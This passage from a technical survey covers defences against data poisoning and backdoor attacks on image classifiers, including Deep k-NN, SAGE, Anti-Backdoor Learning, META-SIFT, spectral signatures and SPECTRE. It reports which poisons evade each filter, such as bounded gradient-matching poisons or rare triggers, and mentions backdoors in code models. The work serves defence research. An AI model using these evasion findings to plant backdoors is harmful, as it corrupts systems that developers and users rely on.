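Copying cannot help if the target belongs to none of the classes, as when an attacker wants a face-recognition system to accept a stranger. To test this, the researchers used photographs of flowers as targets for a CIFAR-10 classifier, which has no flower class. At $k = 50$, the attack still succeeded 66% of the time, though the same setting fully stopped it when the target was a frog. The poisons' other neighbours came from several classes, so no single class had enough votes to beat "ship". Stopping the attack completely took a $k$ above 150, three times the class size, and removed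 more than 70 of the 500 images, 45 of them clean.

All of these results assume the attacker doesn't know that the defender will run the filter. Aghakhani and colleagues point out that an attacker who did know could add poisons solely to sit close to the others and vote for them.

### Poisons that match gradients

Feature collision and its variants suit transfer learning, where the features stay fixed or nearly so, but do poorly when the developer trains a network from scratch. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) took a different approach in *Witches' Brew*. They reasoned that the simplest attack would be to add the target to the training set with the wrong label. A clean-label attacker can't do this, but can instead alter correctly labelled images so that, together, they change the network's weights in the same direction as the mislabelled target would.

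Let $g_t$ be the gradient for the target with the attacker's chosen label, meaning the list of numbers that shows how each weight affects the loss on that example. Let $g_1, \dots, g_P$ be the gradients of the $P$ poisons under their own correct labels. The attacker adjusts the poisons, within a pixel bound, to minimise

$$1 - \frac{\langle g_t,\; g_1 + \dots + g_P \rangle}{\|g_t\|_2\, \|g_1 + \dots + g_P\|_2}.$$

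The value is 0 when the combined gradient of the poisons points in exactly the same direction as the target's gradient. The expression does not require any poison to have features close to the target's, or to match the target's gradient on its own. The attack therefore no longer requires the mismatch that Deep k-NN detects.

Geiping and colleagues trained an 18-layer network from scratch on CIFAR-10, with 1% of the data poisoned by perturbations of up to 16/255. Gradient matching succeeded in 90% of cases, compared with 1.25% for the feature-collision objective and 3.75% for the Bullseye objective. The nearest-neighbour vote is therefore best at catching attacks that rarely succeed in this kind of training.

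The researchers also tested a filter that removes outliers in feature space. They poisoned 4% of CIFAR-10, or 2,000 images, all from one class of 5,000. Removing 500 images from the class caught 248 poisons on average, and removing 1,000 caught 467. Random removal would have caught about 200 and 400, because 40% of the class was poisoned. That proportion makes the test hard for any filter that measures distance from the bulk of a class. They do not describe the filter as a nearest-neighbour vote, so the result is only weak evidence about Deep k-NN in particular.

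In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) tested Deep k-NN on gradient matching, feature collision and Bullseye Polytope. They made 500 CIFAR-10 poisons for each attack and set $k$ to the class size of 5,000, well above twice the number of poisons. The table gives the results for Deep k-NN and for SAGE, the filter they propose, at a bound of 16/255, averaged over 20 poisoned datasets.

| Attack | Poisons removed by Deep k-NN, of 500 | Poisons removed by SAGE, of 500 | Attack success with no filter | After Deep k-NN | After SAGE |
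|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 85 | 497 | 25% | 10% | 0% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 176 | 496 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient matching | 39 | 480 | 95% | 10% | 5% |

Deep k-NN missed most of the poisons from all three attacks, including feature collision, where it had caught 799 of 800 in the earlier study. Since $k$ was large enough, the likely explanation is that most of the poisons had not moved far enough in feature space. The original feature-collision poisons had an overlay of the target and no limit on pixel changes. In the newer test, pixel changes had to stay within a bound, and the attack worked only a quarter of the time. The filter caught more feature-collision poisons as the bound rose, from 34 at 8/255 to 115 at 22/255, which fits this explanation. Its recall was lowest on gradient matching at every bound, where it caught between 19 and 56 poisons.

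At 8/255, the check still flagged gradient-matching poisons about ten times as often as clean images (about 4% against 0.4%), but that recall is far too low for a filter.

The success rate of gradient matching fell from 95% to 10% after Deep k-NN removed only 39 of the 500 poisons, which is surprising. Something else seems to have changed as well, because accuracy on ordinary test images also fell, from 94.9% for the undefended network to 90.1% for the one trained after Deep k-NN. The filter removed only 225 of 50,000 images, too few to explain a drop of almost five percentage points. If the defended networks were also trained differently from the undefended one, that may account for part of the drop in attack success.

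The transfer-learning results are less affected by this problem because accuracy stayed within about half a point. In those experiments, removing about a third of the Bullseye poisons stopped the attack completely at 16/255. A filter can therefore defeat an attack while missing most of its poisons, as with random removal in the earlier study.

### Comparing images with verified poisons

SAGE replaces class labels with a small set of examples that an expert has confirmed as clean or poisoned. The default set for CIFAR-10 has 22 images, two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two confirmed poisons. Han and colleagues argue that clean examples alone only show a defender what is normal, so the defender has to treat every unusual image as suspect. Confirmed poisons also show what this attack looks like.

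The defender first trains a network on CIFAR-100, a separate dataset with 100 classes, to give images of the same class similar features. The network then stays fixed. For each suspect image $x$, the filter computes its similarity $s_j$ to every verified image $j$, as the cosine of the angle between their feature vectors, and combines the results into an estimated probability that $x$ is a poison:

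$$\hat g(x) = \frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s_j}\, g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_j}}.$$

Here $g_j$ is 1 for a verified poison and 0 for a verified clean image, and $\tau$ controls how strongly the closest examples dominate. The filter removes $x$ if the result is at least 0.5.

Clean examples outnumber poisons ten to one, so the filter removes an image $x$ only if it is clearly more similar to the poisons than to the clean images. If $x$ has one similarity score with all 20 clean images and another with both poisons, the second score must exceed the first by more than $\ln(10)/\tau$. Han and colleagues report a learned $\tau$ of about 13 in one appendix test and 3.5 in another, apparently for the same settings. The required gap would be 0.18 in the first test and 0.65 in the second, on a scale from −1 to 1.

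On CIFAR-10, SAGE removed an average of at least 480 of the 500 poisons for every triggerless attack and bound, and kept the attack success rate at 5% or less. It discarded between 770 and 1,000 images, up to half of them clean. On Tiny ImageNet, it found only 126 of 250 Bullseye poisons but cut the attack's success rate from 30% to 10%. Deep k-NN found 78 and cut the success rate to 20%.

The method also reduced the success of four clean-label backdoors, though less completely. Narcissus's success rate fell from 91% to 13%. A faint blended trigger, planted in images chosen to make the backdoor stronger, still worked 46% of the time.

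The choice of clean examples mattered more than their number. When Han and colleagues drew them at random instead of taking two from each class, the filter needed about five confirmed poisons to reach a similar recall. It also removed between 1,500 and 2,200 clean images, several times as many as before. Random selection can leave a class with no clean example, so the filter has no clean reference from that class to compare its images with.

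The confirmed poisons are the hardest part to obtain. If 1% of the training images are poisons, an expert must examine about 200 random images to come across two. At 0.05%, the rate at which Narcissus worked on Tiny ImageNet, the number rises to about 4,000. The expert must also recognise the poisons, and professional inspectors missed over 86% of the clean-label ones. Han and colleagues therefore assume slow forensic examination of each image. An expert could do this by comparing a suspect file with a trusted copy of the original, if one exists.

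Han and colleagues did not test what happens if a poison ends up among the examples marked clean, or if an attacker adapts to the filter. SAGE relies on the unknown poisons resembling the confirmed ones, and they acknowledge that an attacker could make the poisons more varied, though each would then be somewhat weaker. The attacker could do this without knowing which examples the expert had verified.

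## Checks based on training loss

Training computes a loss for every image, so a defender can rank a whole dataset by loss without searching for neighbours or asking an expert to verify examples. A poison can stand out with an unusually high or low loss, often depending on whether the network has already learned the attacker's trigger.

### Cross-entropy loss

Image classifiers usually train with the cross-entropy loss. If the network gives probability $p$ to the class on an image's label, the loss on that image is

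$$\ell = -\ln p.$$

A ten-class network that has learned nothing gives each class a probability of about 0.1, which makes the loss 2.3. As training goes on, the images spread out:

- A picture of a ship carries the label "bird". The network recognises the ship and gives "bird" a probability of 0.01, so the loss is 4.6.
- An ordinary picture of a bird carries the label "bird". The network gives it 0.9, and the loss is 0.11.
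- A picture labelled "bird" has a trigger square in the corner, and the network learned early on that the square goes with "bird". It gives the label 0.99, and the loss is 0.01.

The probability also determines how much an image affects training. Each update raises the score of the labelled class in proportion to $1 - p$, so the mislabelled ship affects the network about 100 times as much as the image with the trigger.

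The loss on a BadNets poison depends on the data used to train the network. For example, the poison might be an image of a ship with a square in the corner and the label "bird". A network trained only on clean images has not learned to associate the square with "bird", so its loss on the poison is high. Training on the poisoned dataset soon teaches a network this association and lowers the loss. A defender who ranks images by loss therefore has to know which network was used.

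### Relabelled images with high loss

Before designing their own attack, Turner and colleagues tested a loss filter on the standard relabelling attack. They trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images and used it to score a CIFAR-10 training set in which 100 of the 50,000 images were poisons with changed labels. The classifier gave most of the poisons' labels a probability near zero. The researchers then inspected the 300 images with the lowest label probabilities, and therefore the highest losses, and found over 20 clearly mislabelled poisons.

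A random sample of 300 images would have contained 0.6 poisons on average, so the filter gave the inspector more than 30 times as many to find. The other 280 or so images that the filter selected were clean. A network trained on so few examples is probably wrong about many ordinary pictures too.

Nearly 80 poisons were not among the 300. When the researchers reproduced the BadNets attack, about 75 poisons were enough to create an effective backdoor, so deleting only the ones they found might not have stopped it. They were concerned that finding some poisons would lead to further inspection. Someone who has seen several ships and deer labelled "bird", all with the same square, can search the rest of the dataset for the square.

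Label-consistent poisons get past the human inspector in this procedure more easily than they get past the filter. Pixel changes that confuse one network tend to confuse others, so a classifier trained on clean data may well rank these poisons high, and it should do the same with feature-collision poisons. The inspector then finds a believable label and keeps the image. Human review can therefore weaken the defense against these attacks by restoring poisons that automatic deletion would have removed. However, automatic deletion also removes many unusual but clean images.

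### Label-consistent poisons during training

The result changes when the loss comes from the network being trained on the poisons. Turner and colleagues (2019) poisoned 300 images of one class and tracked their loss. The poisons had a similar loss to clean images throughout training, and often a substantially smaller one.

The researchers also measured the loss on the same 300 images without the trigger. It stayed high throughout training, although the network classified ordinary test images well. As the attacker intended, the network had learned to recognise these images by their trigger and learned little from the rest of their content.

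A defender who used this network to look for high losses would miss the poisons, and might even rank them among the safest images in the dataset. Removing the trigger would expose them, but the defender doesn't know what the trigger is. Measuring the loss with a network trained on separate clean data is a rough substitute, because the trigger doesn't lower the loss on a network that wasn't trained with it.

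### Anti-Backdoor Learning

If a network learns the trigger quickly, its poisons should be among the first images to reach a low loss. Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Anti-Backdoor Learning* by poisoning 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks and plotting the average loss of the poisons and of the clean images. For each attack, the poisons' loss fell much faster than the clean images' loss during the first few epochs (passes through the training set). For six of the attacks, it was almost zero after two epochs. The striped SIG trigger and two attacks that work through the network's features took longer.

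The loss on poisoned examples fell faster for stronger attacks, and for the same attack at a higher poisoning rate. Li and colleagues argue that attackers can't easily avoid this, because a trigger works by being a simpler predictor of the target class than the varied appearance of real birds or ships. A trigger that the network learns slowly either fails or needs many more poisons. If so, an attack that hides its poisons from the loss ranking loses some of its strength.

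Deleting the images with the lowest loss after a few epochs is still a poor defence. The plotted curves are averages, and some poisons keep a high loss. Several attacks succeed with only 50 or 100 poisons, so the few left in the training set can be enough for an attack to work. Waiting longer doesn't help, because by about the twentieth epoch many clean images have a low loss too.

Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) widens the gap in loss between poisoned and clean images before it ranks them. It sets a loss threshold of 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of 0.61 on the image's label. When the loss on an image falls below the threshold, training raises it again. The loss on clean images stays near the threshold, while the loss on poisons drops so quickly that it falls well below. After 20 epochs, ABL isolates the 1% of images with the lowest loss, or 500 images on CIFAR-10.

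With BadNets at a 10% poisoning rate, every isolated image was a poison on all three datasets tested. Without the threshold, poisons made up 26% of the isolated images on CIFAR-10, 89% on GTSRB and 21% on a subset of ImageNet. Picking images at random would give 10%, so the plain ranking was only two to three times better than chance on CIFAR-10 and the ImageNet subset.

All 500 isolated images were poisoned, but they were only a tenth of the 5,000 poisons. When the researchers deleted them and retrained from scratch, the backdoor still worked every time. ABL therefore continues training on the whole dataset, then spends the last 20 epochs raising the loss on the isolated images while keeping it low on the rest. This breaks the link between the trigger and the target class, even though most of the poisons are still in the data.

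The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10 at two poisoning rates. The trigger in the Dynamic attack differs from image to image.

| Attack | Labels of the poisons | 10% poisoned, no defence | 10% poisoned, ABL | 1% poisoned, no defence | 1% poisoned, ABL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Changed | 100% | 3.0% | 99.5% | 3.0% |
| Blend | Changed | 100% | 16.2% | 99.5% | 8.6% |
| Dynamic | Changed | 100% | 18.5% | 99.9% | 13.4% |
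| SIG | Correct | 99.5% | 0.1% | 62.1% | 0.01% |
| Label-consistent | Correct | 99.8% | 0% | 54.4% | 0% |

The two attacks with correct labels were the easiest to stop, so correct labels did not help them evade a method that looks for images the network learns too easily. The 1% columns are more informative for these attacks, because a clean-label attacker poisons only the target class, and poisoning 10% of CIFAR-10 would mean poisoning every image in that class.

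ABL was weakest against triggers that blend into the picture. Besides Blend and Dynamic, an attack that combines content from existing classes also got through, succeeding 29.8% of the time. On GTSRB, Blend still worked 24.6% of the time. Li and colleagues suspect that a pattern mixed into the background resembles flaws in clean images. ABL also struggled when most of the dataset was poisoned. At a 70% poisoning rate, Blend succeeded 62% of the time and Dynamic 69%, though BadNets stayed at 5%.

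ABL's isolation rate is fixed, so it isolates 1% of the images even when all of them are clean. This does little harm to the model, whose accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 fell from 89.1% to 88.4%, but it means the isolated set is not in itself evidence of an attack. A curator who wants to know whether a dataset contains poisons would have to look at the 500 isolated images. If they share a pattern, the curator can use them as the suspicious group that averaging requires.

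ABL works only if the set it isolates contains plenty of poisons. Li and colleagues assume that the poisoning rate is well above 1%, and 1% is the lowest rate at which they report results. Narcissus succeeded on Tiny-ImageNet at a rate of 0.05%, where at most one in 20 isolated images could be a poison, even with a perfect ranking. Li and colleagues also say that an attacker might try to keep the loss on the poisons above the threshold, though they knew of no way to do this without controlling the training.

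### Availability poisons

Some poisons, called availability attacks or unlearnable examples, are meant to make a dataset useless for training. Someone might add them to their photographs before posting, so that a company that collects the pictures can't train a useful model on them. One version, error-minimising noise, adjusts the pixels to make the training loss as low as possible, on the reasoning that a network with no errors to correct will learn nothing.

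When the attacker alters every image, ranking by loss stops working because there are no clean images that the network learns more slowly. The poisoned dataset is still unusual as a whole. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, separated the perturbations of four such attacks from the images, gave each perturbation the label of its image, and trained a linear classifier on them. This is about the simplest image classifier there is, since it computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the pixel values.

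The linear classifier learned the correct label for 100% of the perturbations from three of the attacks. For the fourth attack, which came in two versions, it learned 100% of one and 91.5% of the other. The same kind of classifier, trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, correctly labeled only 49.9% of its training images. The perturbations are therefore linearly separable, or nearly so, meaning that flat boundaries in pixel space divide them by class.

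Yu and colleagues then tested whether this property is enough to make an attack work. They generated random patterns in ten clusters, one for each class, enlarged them into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and scaled them to the same l2 norm as a change of 6/255 to every pixel value. Generating the patterns did not require the images and took under three seconds, whereas error-minimising noise for CIFAR-10 took about an hour. A network trained on the altered images scored 13.5% on clean test images, compared with 94.7% when trained without the patterns and 10% for guessing. It had learned the faint patterns instead of the animals and vehicles because the patterns were easier to learn.

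The attack papers call these perturbations imperceptible, and a person may well see nothing odd in the photographs. But the perturbations work because they are extremely easy for a network to learn, which also makes them easy for a simple program to find. Someone who posts altered photographs may accept this, since they want the pictures to look normal to friends and don't much mind if a company discovers the noise but can't remove it.

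Like the image-similarity scores, the test by Yu and colleagues requires the perturbations and therefore the original images. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (2023) removes that requirement for some attacks. It proves that in certain poisoned datasets the images themselves are linearly separable, and finds that a perturbation bound of 8/255 is large enough for this on CIFAR-10. A curator could therefore train a linear classifier on the suspect images. If the classifier fits nearly all of a dataset like CIFAR-10, where it should fit about half, something in the images reveals the labels. For an unfamiliar dataset, the curator would need similar clean images to know what accuracy to expect.

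A normal score would not show that the dataset is clean. *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (2023) argues that an availability attack can work without linearly separable perturbations. However, some attacks still use them. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) deliberately designs perturbations that linear models can easily match to the labels.

Test accuracy does not always give as clear a warning as the collapse to 13.5%. When Yu and colleagues altered a random 20% of CIFAR-10, the trained network scored 94.0%, almost the same as a network trained only on the other 80%. The network learned enough from the clean images that a developer checking overall accuracy would have had no reason to suspect the altered ones.

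### Splitting the dataset with META-SIFT

Loss filters often need a network trained only on clean data, as in the experiment with 1,024 clean images. Zeng and colleagues designed META-SIFT for defenders who have no such images. They observe that poisoning changes an image, its label or both, so a network trained on the clean part of a dataset should do badly on the poisoned part. META-SIFT searches for the split of the dataset that gives a network trained on one part the highest loss on the other. It treats the training part as clean, assuming that poisons make up less than half of the data.

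Trying every possible division would take far too long, so META-SIFT gives each image a weight between 0 and 1 for how firmly it belongs in the training part. A small second network sets the weight from the image's current loss. The procedure has these steps:

1. Train a classifier for one epoch with every image at full weight.
2. Take a batch of images and make a trial update to the classifier, counting each image according to its weight.
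3. Measure the trial classifier's loss on the images with low weights, and adjust the weighting network to make that loss higher.
4. Update the classifier properly with the new weights, and continue until every image has been in a batch once.
5. Repeat the whole process several times from different random starting points.
6. Let each resulting pair of networks weigh a randomly cropped, rotated, flipped and blurred copy of every image, average the weights, and keep the highest-weighted images in each class.

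The random changes help because the weight of a clean image should stay high however someone crops or blurs it.

Zeng and colleagues tested META-SIFT on CIFAR-10 with 12 kinds of poisoning, including feature collision, the label-consistent backdoor and Narcissus. In all 12 settings, it selected 1,000 images, 100 from each class, and every one was clean. The three clean-label attacks poisoned a tenth of the target class, so 100 images drawn at random from that class would all be clean only about once in 40,000 draws. A simpler ranking by early loss did worse than random selection against several of the attacks. META-SIFT took about 500 seconds on a graphics processor, roughly a tenth of the time needed to train a full model.

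The images META-SIFT selected were good enough to use in other checks. The frequency detector described earlier needs 100 clean reference images and fails if even one is a poison. It caught 88.5% of BadNets images with references from META-SIFT, 89.3% with references known to be clean, and 44.9% with references drawn at random from the poisoned data.

A precision of 100% on 1,000 images is a much weaker result than separating the whole dataset, because META-SIFT only had to select the 2% of CIFAR-10 that seemed most likely to be clean and could leave out any doubtful image. On GTSRB, Zeng and colleagues asked for larger subsets. META-SIFT separated clean from poisoned images almost perfectly for BadNets, but for Narcissus its precision stayed high only up to about 2,000 images, or 5% of the data. META-SIFT can therefore give a defender a small set of images that are safe to trust, but it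 does not identify the Narcissus poisons among the rest.

### Loss ranking in a label audit

Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, compared loss ranking with other filters on FLIP, an attack that changes only labels. The attacker first trains networks on a copy of the data with an ordinary backdoor, then works out which labels to change so that training on the untouched images resembles the backdoored training. Changing 1,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 labels made a network classify 99.7% of trucks with the trigger as deer, although no training image contained the trigger.

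The researchers ranked the images by their loss under the network trained on the false labels. The poisons tended to have higher losses than clean images, unlike the backdoor poisons in the ABL experiments. This is probably because a FLIP poison has no trigger, so the network has no easy way to fit the false label.

For the attack on trucks, the ranking had an AUROC of 0.893, where 0.5 is chance. Because clean images outnumbered poisons 32 to 1, a defender would still have had to delete 14,382 clean images to catch 90% of the poisons. When the attacker wanted dogs classified as cats, the AUROC was 0.757 and the defender would have had to delete 29,393 clean images, more than half of the dataset.

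Dey and Islam got much better results with a public image network that had not been trained on the dataset's labels. They averaged the features of each class and flagged images whose features were closer to another class's average than to their own label's. This filter caught 90% of the poisons but also flagged 69 clean images for trucks and 2,082 for dogs.

Loss ranking still did better than a Deep k-NN check on the poisoned network's features. On the dog attack, loss ranking had an average precision of 0.102, against 0.049 for Deep k-NN and 0.03 for a random order. Training on false labels had moved the poisons' features towards the wrong class slightly more completely than it had lowered their loss.

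For several of the filters, the researchers also retrained a network on the images each one kept, and a higher detection score did not always mean a less successful attack. Confident Learning, an established method that uses a model's predicted probabilities to find wrong labels, had an AUROC of 0.959 on the dog attack, slightly above the class-average filter's 0.951. When each filter deleted 2,728 images, the attack still succeeded 67.3% of the time after Confident Learning and 25.7% after the class-average filter. AUROC measures the whole ranking, which is mostly clean images that both methods place correctly. But a defender deletes only the top-ranked images, and Confident Learning had put about half as many poisons there as the class-average filter had.

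## Spectral and clustering checks

Training on poisoned data can hide a poison from a loss ranking, because the network learns to fit it. If the poison is a backdoor, the same training can expose it in feature space. When a network has learned to classify any image with a certain trigger as a bird, its features must change when the trigger is present, and they often change similarly across triggered images. Spectral and clustering checks search each class for a group of images separated by this change. They require no verified clean images, and they use features from a network trained on the suspect data, whereas Deep k-NN needs a network that has not been trained on it.

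### Spectral Signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, proposed this procedure:

1. Train a network on the whole suspect dataset.
2. Take all the images with one label and record their features $f(x_1), \dots, f(x_n)$ in a late layer.
3. Compute the average $\bar f$ of these features and subtract it from each image's features.
4. Find the direction $v$, a vector of length 1, along which the centred features vary most.
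5. Give each image the score $s_i = \big(v \cdot (f(x_i) - \bar f)\big)^2$, its squared distance from the average along that direction.
6. Remove the images with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisons expected.
7. Do the same for every other label, then train a new network on the remaining images.

"Spectral" refers to the spectrum of a covariance matrix, which lists how much the features vary in different directions. It does not refer to the frequencies in an image.

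Suppose a class has 95 clean images scattered around 0 and 5 poisons scattered around 10 along one direction of feature space, and each group has a variance of 1 in every direction. The average of all 100 images is 0.5. The variance along the direction that separates the groups is

$$1 + 0.05 \times 0.95 \times 10^2 = 5.75,$$

against 1 in the other directions, so step 4 finds it. The poisons score about $(10 - 0.5)^2 \approx 90$ and the clean images about 1. Removing the eight highest scores takes out all five poisons and three clean images.

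If the poisons are scattered around 1 instead, the variance along that direction is only 1.05. When the true variance is 1, the variance measured from a sample of 100 images is typically off by about 0.14, so step 4 will probably pick some other direction. Knowing the right direction would hardly help, because the poisons would have an average score of about 2 and one clean image in 20 would score 4 or more.

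In general, poisons that make up a share $r$ of a class add $r(1-r)$ times the squared distance between the two group averages to the variance. Tran and colleagues prove that the check can separate the groups if

$$\|\mu_{\text{clean}} - \mu_{\text{poison}}\|_2^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{r},$$

where $\mu_{\text{clean}}$ and $\mu_{\text{poison}}$ are the averages and $\sigma^2$ is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. "Separate" here means that some cut-off exists with less than a share $r$ of the clean images above it and less than a share $r$ of the poisons below it.

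In the first example, the right-hand side is 120 and the squared distance is 100, so the condition fails although the check works. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Tran and colleagues did not try to find the smallest constant. It still shows that detection gets harder as poisons become rarer. To meet it, the averages must be about 11 standard deviations apart when poisons make up 5% of a class, and about 24 when they make up 1%. Only the share within the class matters. On CIFAR-10, 250 poisons are 0.5% of the dataset but about 5% of the class whose label they carry.

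### Results on relabelled poisons

Tran and colleagues tested the check on CIFAR-10 with triggers made of a single pixel, an X or an L. Every poisoned image came from another class, so its label was wrong. When they added airplanes with a trigger to the bird class, the largest singular value, which measures the spread along the top direction, rose from 1,194 to 1,613. The second largest rose only from 1,116 to 1,207.

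The tests covered 18 versions of the attack on one network design. With 500 poisons, the check left at most 7 in the data in any run. With 250, it left 10 or fewer in 15 of the 18 runs and 57 in the worst. Even in that run, the retrained network assigned only 2% of triggered images to the target class, compared with 1.2% for a network trained on clean data.

The same calculation on raw pixels failed, because ordinary images of a class differ from one another far more than a small trigger changes them. Training amplifies the trigger because the trigger predicts the label so well. The check also worked when the researchers made a class more varied by merging cats and dogs into a single class of pets. They added mislabelled automobiles with a trigger, and the check removed every poison in all eight runs.

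The number of images the check removes depends on the defender's guess in step 6, even when the dataset contains no poisons. With a guess of 500, it removes 750 images from each of the ten classes, or 15% of CIFAR-10. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) later found, in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, that the check removed 15% of a clean dataset and accuracy fell from 92.0% to 90.9%.

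### Activation Clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, divided the images into two groups instead of ranking them along one direction. They too trained a network on the suspect data and treated each class separately. They reduced the last hidden layer's features to ten numbers per image, then applied two-means clustering, which splits the images so that each lies as close as possible to the centre of its own group.

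Two-means always produces two groups, including in a class without poisons, so the defender must then decide whether one of them is poisoned. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues propose three ways to decide:

- Compare the sizes of the groups. Clean classes tended to split roughly in half, while poisons formed a smaller group of their own.
- Compute the silhouette score, which measures how much closer images lie to their own group than to the other. A high score suggests two real groups.
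- Train a new network without the suspect group and use it to classify that group. If most of the images get a different label from their own, the group is probably poisoned.

The third method worked best but requires extra training. The researchers divided the number of images that kept their label by the number assigned to the most common other class. The ratio was at most 0.13 for poisoned groups and at least 3.5 for clean groups. The results of the other two methods were less clear. One clean class of handwritten digits split 30 to 70, almost the same as the 29 to 71 split of a class of warning signs in which 30% of the images were poisons. The poisoned warning signs had a silhouette score of 0.09, no higher than that of the clean ones.

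On handwritten digits with 10% of the data poisoned, the method put 99.97% of the images in the correct group, compared with 58.6% when the researchers clustered the pixels directly. It made no errors in grouping traffic signs or movie reviews with a fixed signature as the trigger. All of these poisons carried wrong labels and made up at least a tenth of their class.

Two-means has more trouble finding small groups of poisons. If the clean images have a variance of 1, cutting them in half reduces the average squared distance to a centre by about 0.64. Splitting off poisons that make up 5% of the class at a distance of 10 reduces it by 4.75, so the algorithm finds them. Splitting off poisons that make up 1% at a distance of 5 reduces it by only 0.25, so the algorithm cuts the clean images in half.

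*Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) applies the check to neural networks that process source code, and *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the spectral check to them. In the 2025 experiments, every attack succeeded 100% of the time, even with 1% of the data poisoned.

### SPECTRE

Step 4 of the spectral check has a weakness, because the direction of greatest variance may reflect an ordinary difference among clean images, such as pose or background. The first step of SPECTRE, a defence by Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), addresses this.

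If the clean images in the example with poisons around 10 also vary along a second direction with a standard deviation of 3, the variance in that direction is 9. This exceeds the 5.75 along the first direction, so the check picks the second. If the poisons vary along the second direction as the clean images do, their scores look ordinary.

SPECTRE first whitens the features, rescaling them so that clean images have a variance of 1 in every direction. The variance in the second direction then falls from 9 to 1, while the variance in the poisoned direction stays at 5.75, so the poisons stand out again. The defender must base the rescaling on the clean images alone, because using the whole class would reduce the variance in the poisoned direction to 1 too.

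The defender doesn't know which images are clean, so SPECTRE uses a robust estimator, a statistical method that a small share of bad examples can't distort much. The estimator needs far more examples than features. A CIFAR-10 class has only about 5,000 images, and the network in this study produced 4,096 features, so SPECTRE first keeps only the $k$ directions with the greatest variance. No fixed $k$ worked for all attacks, so SPECTRE tries many values and keeps the one that leaves the strongest signature after whitening. It also uses signature strength to decide which class is poisoned, and it chose correctly for every attack with a success rate above 33%.

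The last change is to the score. For an image with whitened features $\tilde h$, SPECTRE computes

$$\tau = \frac{\tilde h^{\top} Q\, \tilde h}{\operatorname{Tr}(Q)}, \qquad Q = \exp\left(\frac{\alpha(\tilde\Sigma - I)}{\|\tilde\Sigma\|_2 - 1}\right),$$

where $\tilde\Sigma$ is the covariance of all the whitened features, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\|\tilde\Sigma\|_2$ is the variance in the top direction. This is a weighted average of the squared distances along all $k$ directions, with more weight on those with more variance. When $\alpha = 0$ every direction counts equally, and as $\alpha$ grows the score approaches the one in step 5. Hayase and colleagues use $\alpha = 4$. In one attack with 500 poisons, the top direction alone left 118 of them in the data, and the weighted average left none.

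The SPECTRE paper tests the defence on truck images relabelled as deer, with changed pixels or faint stripes as the trigger. Some attacks split the poisons into groups with different triggers, which spreads the signature over several directions. On the single-pixel attack with 500 poisons, the original spectral check cut the success rate from 94.2% to 0.4%. With 250 poisons, the attack still succeeded 88.0% of the time after that check. With 125, the success rate rose from 62.7% to 83.4%, because the check removed clean images and increased the poisons' share of the class. After SPECTRE, no pixel or stripe attack succeeded more than 0.4% of the time.

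The plain check failed at 250 poisons, in contrast to Tran and colleagues' results at the same number. However, a single pixel is a very small signal, and *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) also notes that features separate poorly for single-pixel triggers on CIFAR-10.

A whitening step trained on one kind of data may not suit another. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested SPECTRE on distilled datasets, small synthetic sets that stand in for much larger ones during training. SPECTRE separated the poisons well for images of house numbers but not for CIFAR-10, and its accuracy never exceeded 50% on a third dataset. Distilled sets contain few images, which may make the variance of the clean data hard to estimate.

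### Clean-label poisons

A relabelled poison differs from its new class in having both the trigger and the features of its original class. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues suggest that the original-class features help their method. The network must still tell ordinary ships from birds, so a ship labelled "bird" keeps some ship-like features and lies away from the birds.

A clean-label backdoor poison in the bird class is a real bird image, so only the trigger separates it from the other birds. For example, suppose ship-like features put an image 8 units from the average bird and the trigger moves it 6 units in a perpendicular direction. A ship with the trigger, mislabeled as a bird, is then 10 units away, while a bird with the trigger is 6 units away. If the poisons make up 5% of the class, the ships add 4.75 to the variance along the direction of their shift from the average bird, and the birds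 add 1.71. Activation Clustering's best way of identifying a poisoned group also fails, because a network trained without the triggered birds would probably still classify most of them as birds.

The attack can reduce this advantage. Turner and colleagues made their label-consistent images hard to classify so that the network would rely on the trigger, and greater reliance should move the features further.

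Hayase and colleagues tested the three checks on label-consistent poisons made with pixel changes bounded under either the l2 or the l-infinity norm, or with an image generator. Each check could remove 1.5 times as many images as there were poisons.

| How the images were made harder | Poisons | Attack success, no defence | Removed by spectral check | Removed by clustering | Removed by SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
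| l2-bounded changes | 250 | 93.2% | 250 | 140 | 250 |
| l2-bounded changes | 125 | 84.3% | 1 | 17 | 125 |
| l2-bounded changes | 62 | 85.6% | 0 | 5 | 62 |
| l-infinity-bounded changes | 250 | 89.4% | 250 | 245 | 250 |
| l-infinity-bounded changes | 125 | 74.4% | 0 | 24 | 125 |
| l-infinity-bounded changes | 62 | 47.2% | 0 | 5 | 62 |
| Image generator | 250 | 58.4% | 47 | 78 | 250 |
| Image generator | 125 | 68.0% | 28 | 20 | 125 |
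| Image generator | 62 | 26.1% | 0 | 2 | 62 |

The original spectral check removed every poison for the two strongest attacks and missed most of them for the others. Where it removed none or one of the 125 poisons, choosing images at random would have caught about five. The clustering column understates what a defender could do with Activation Clustering, because Hayase and colleagues simplified the method. They used knowledge of the poisons to pick one of the two groups, then removed images from it at random until they reached the limit.

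SPECTRE's perfect results show that these poisons were separate from clean images in feature space and overlapped with them only along the direction of greatest variance. Testing an attack's poisons against the 2018 check alone therefore can't show that their features look like those of clean images.

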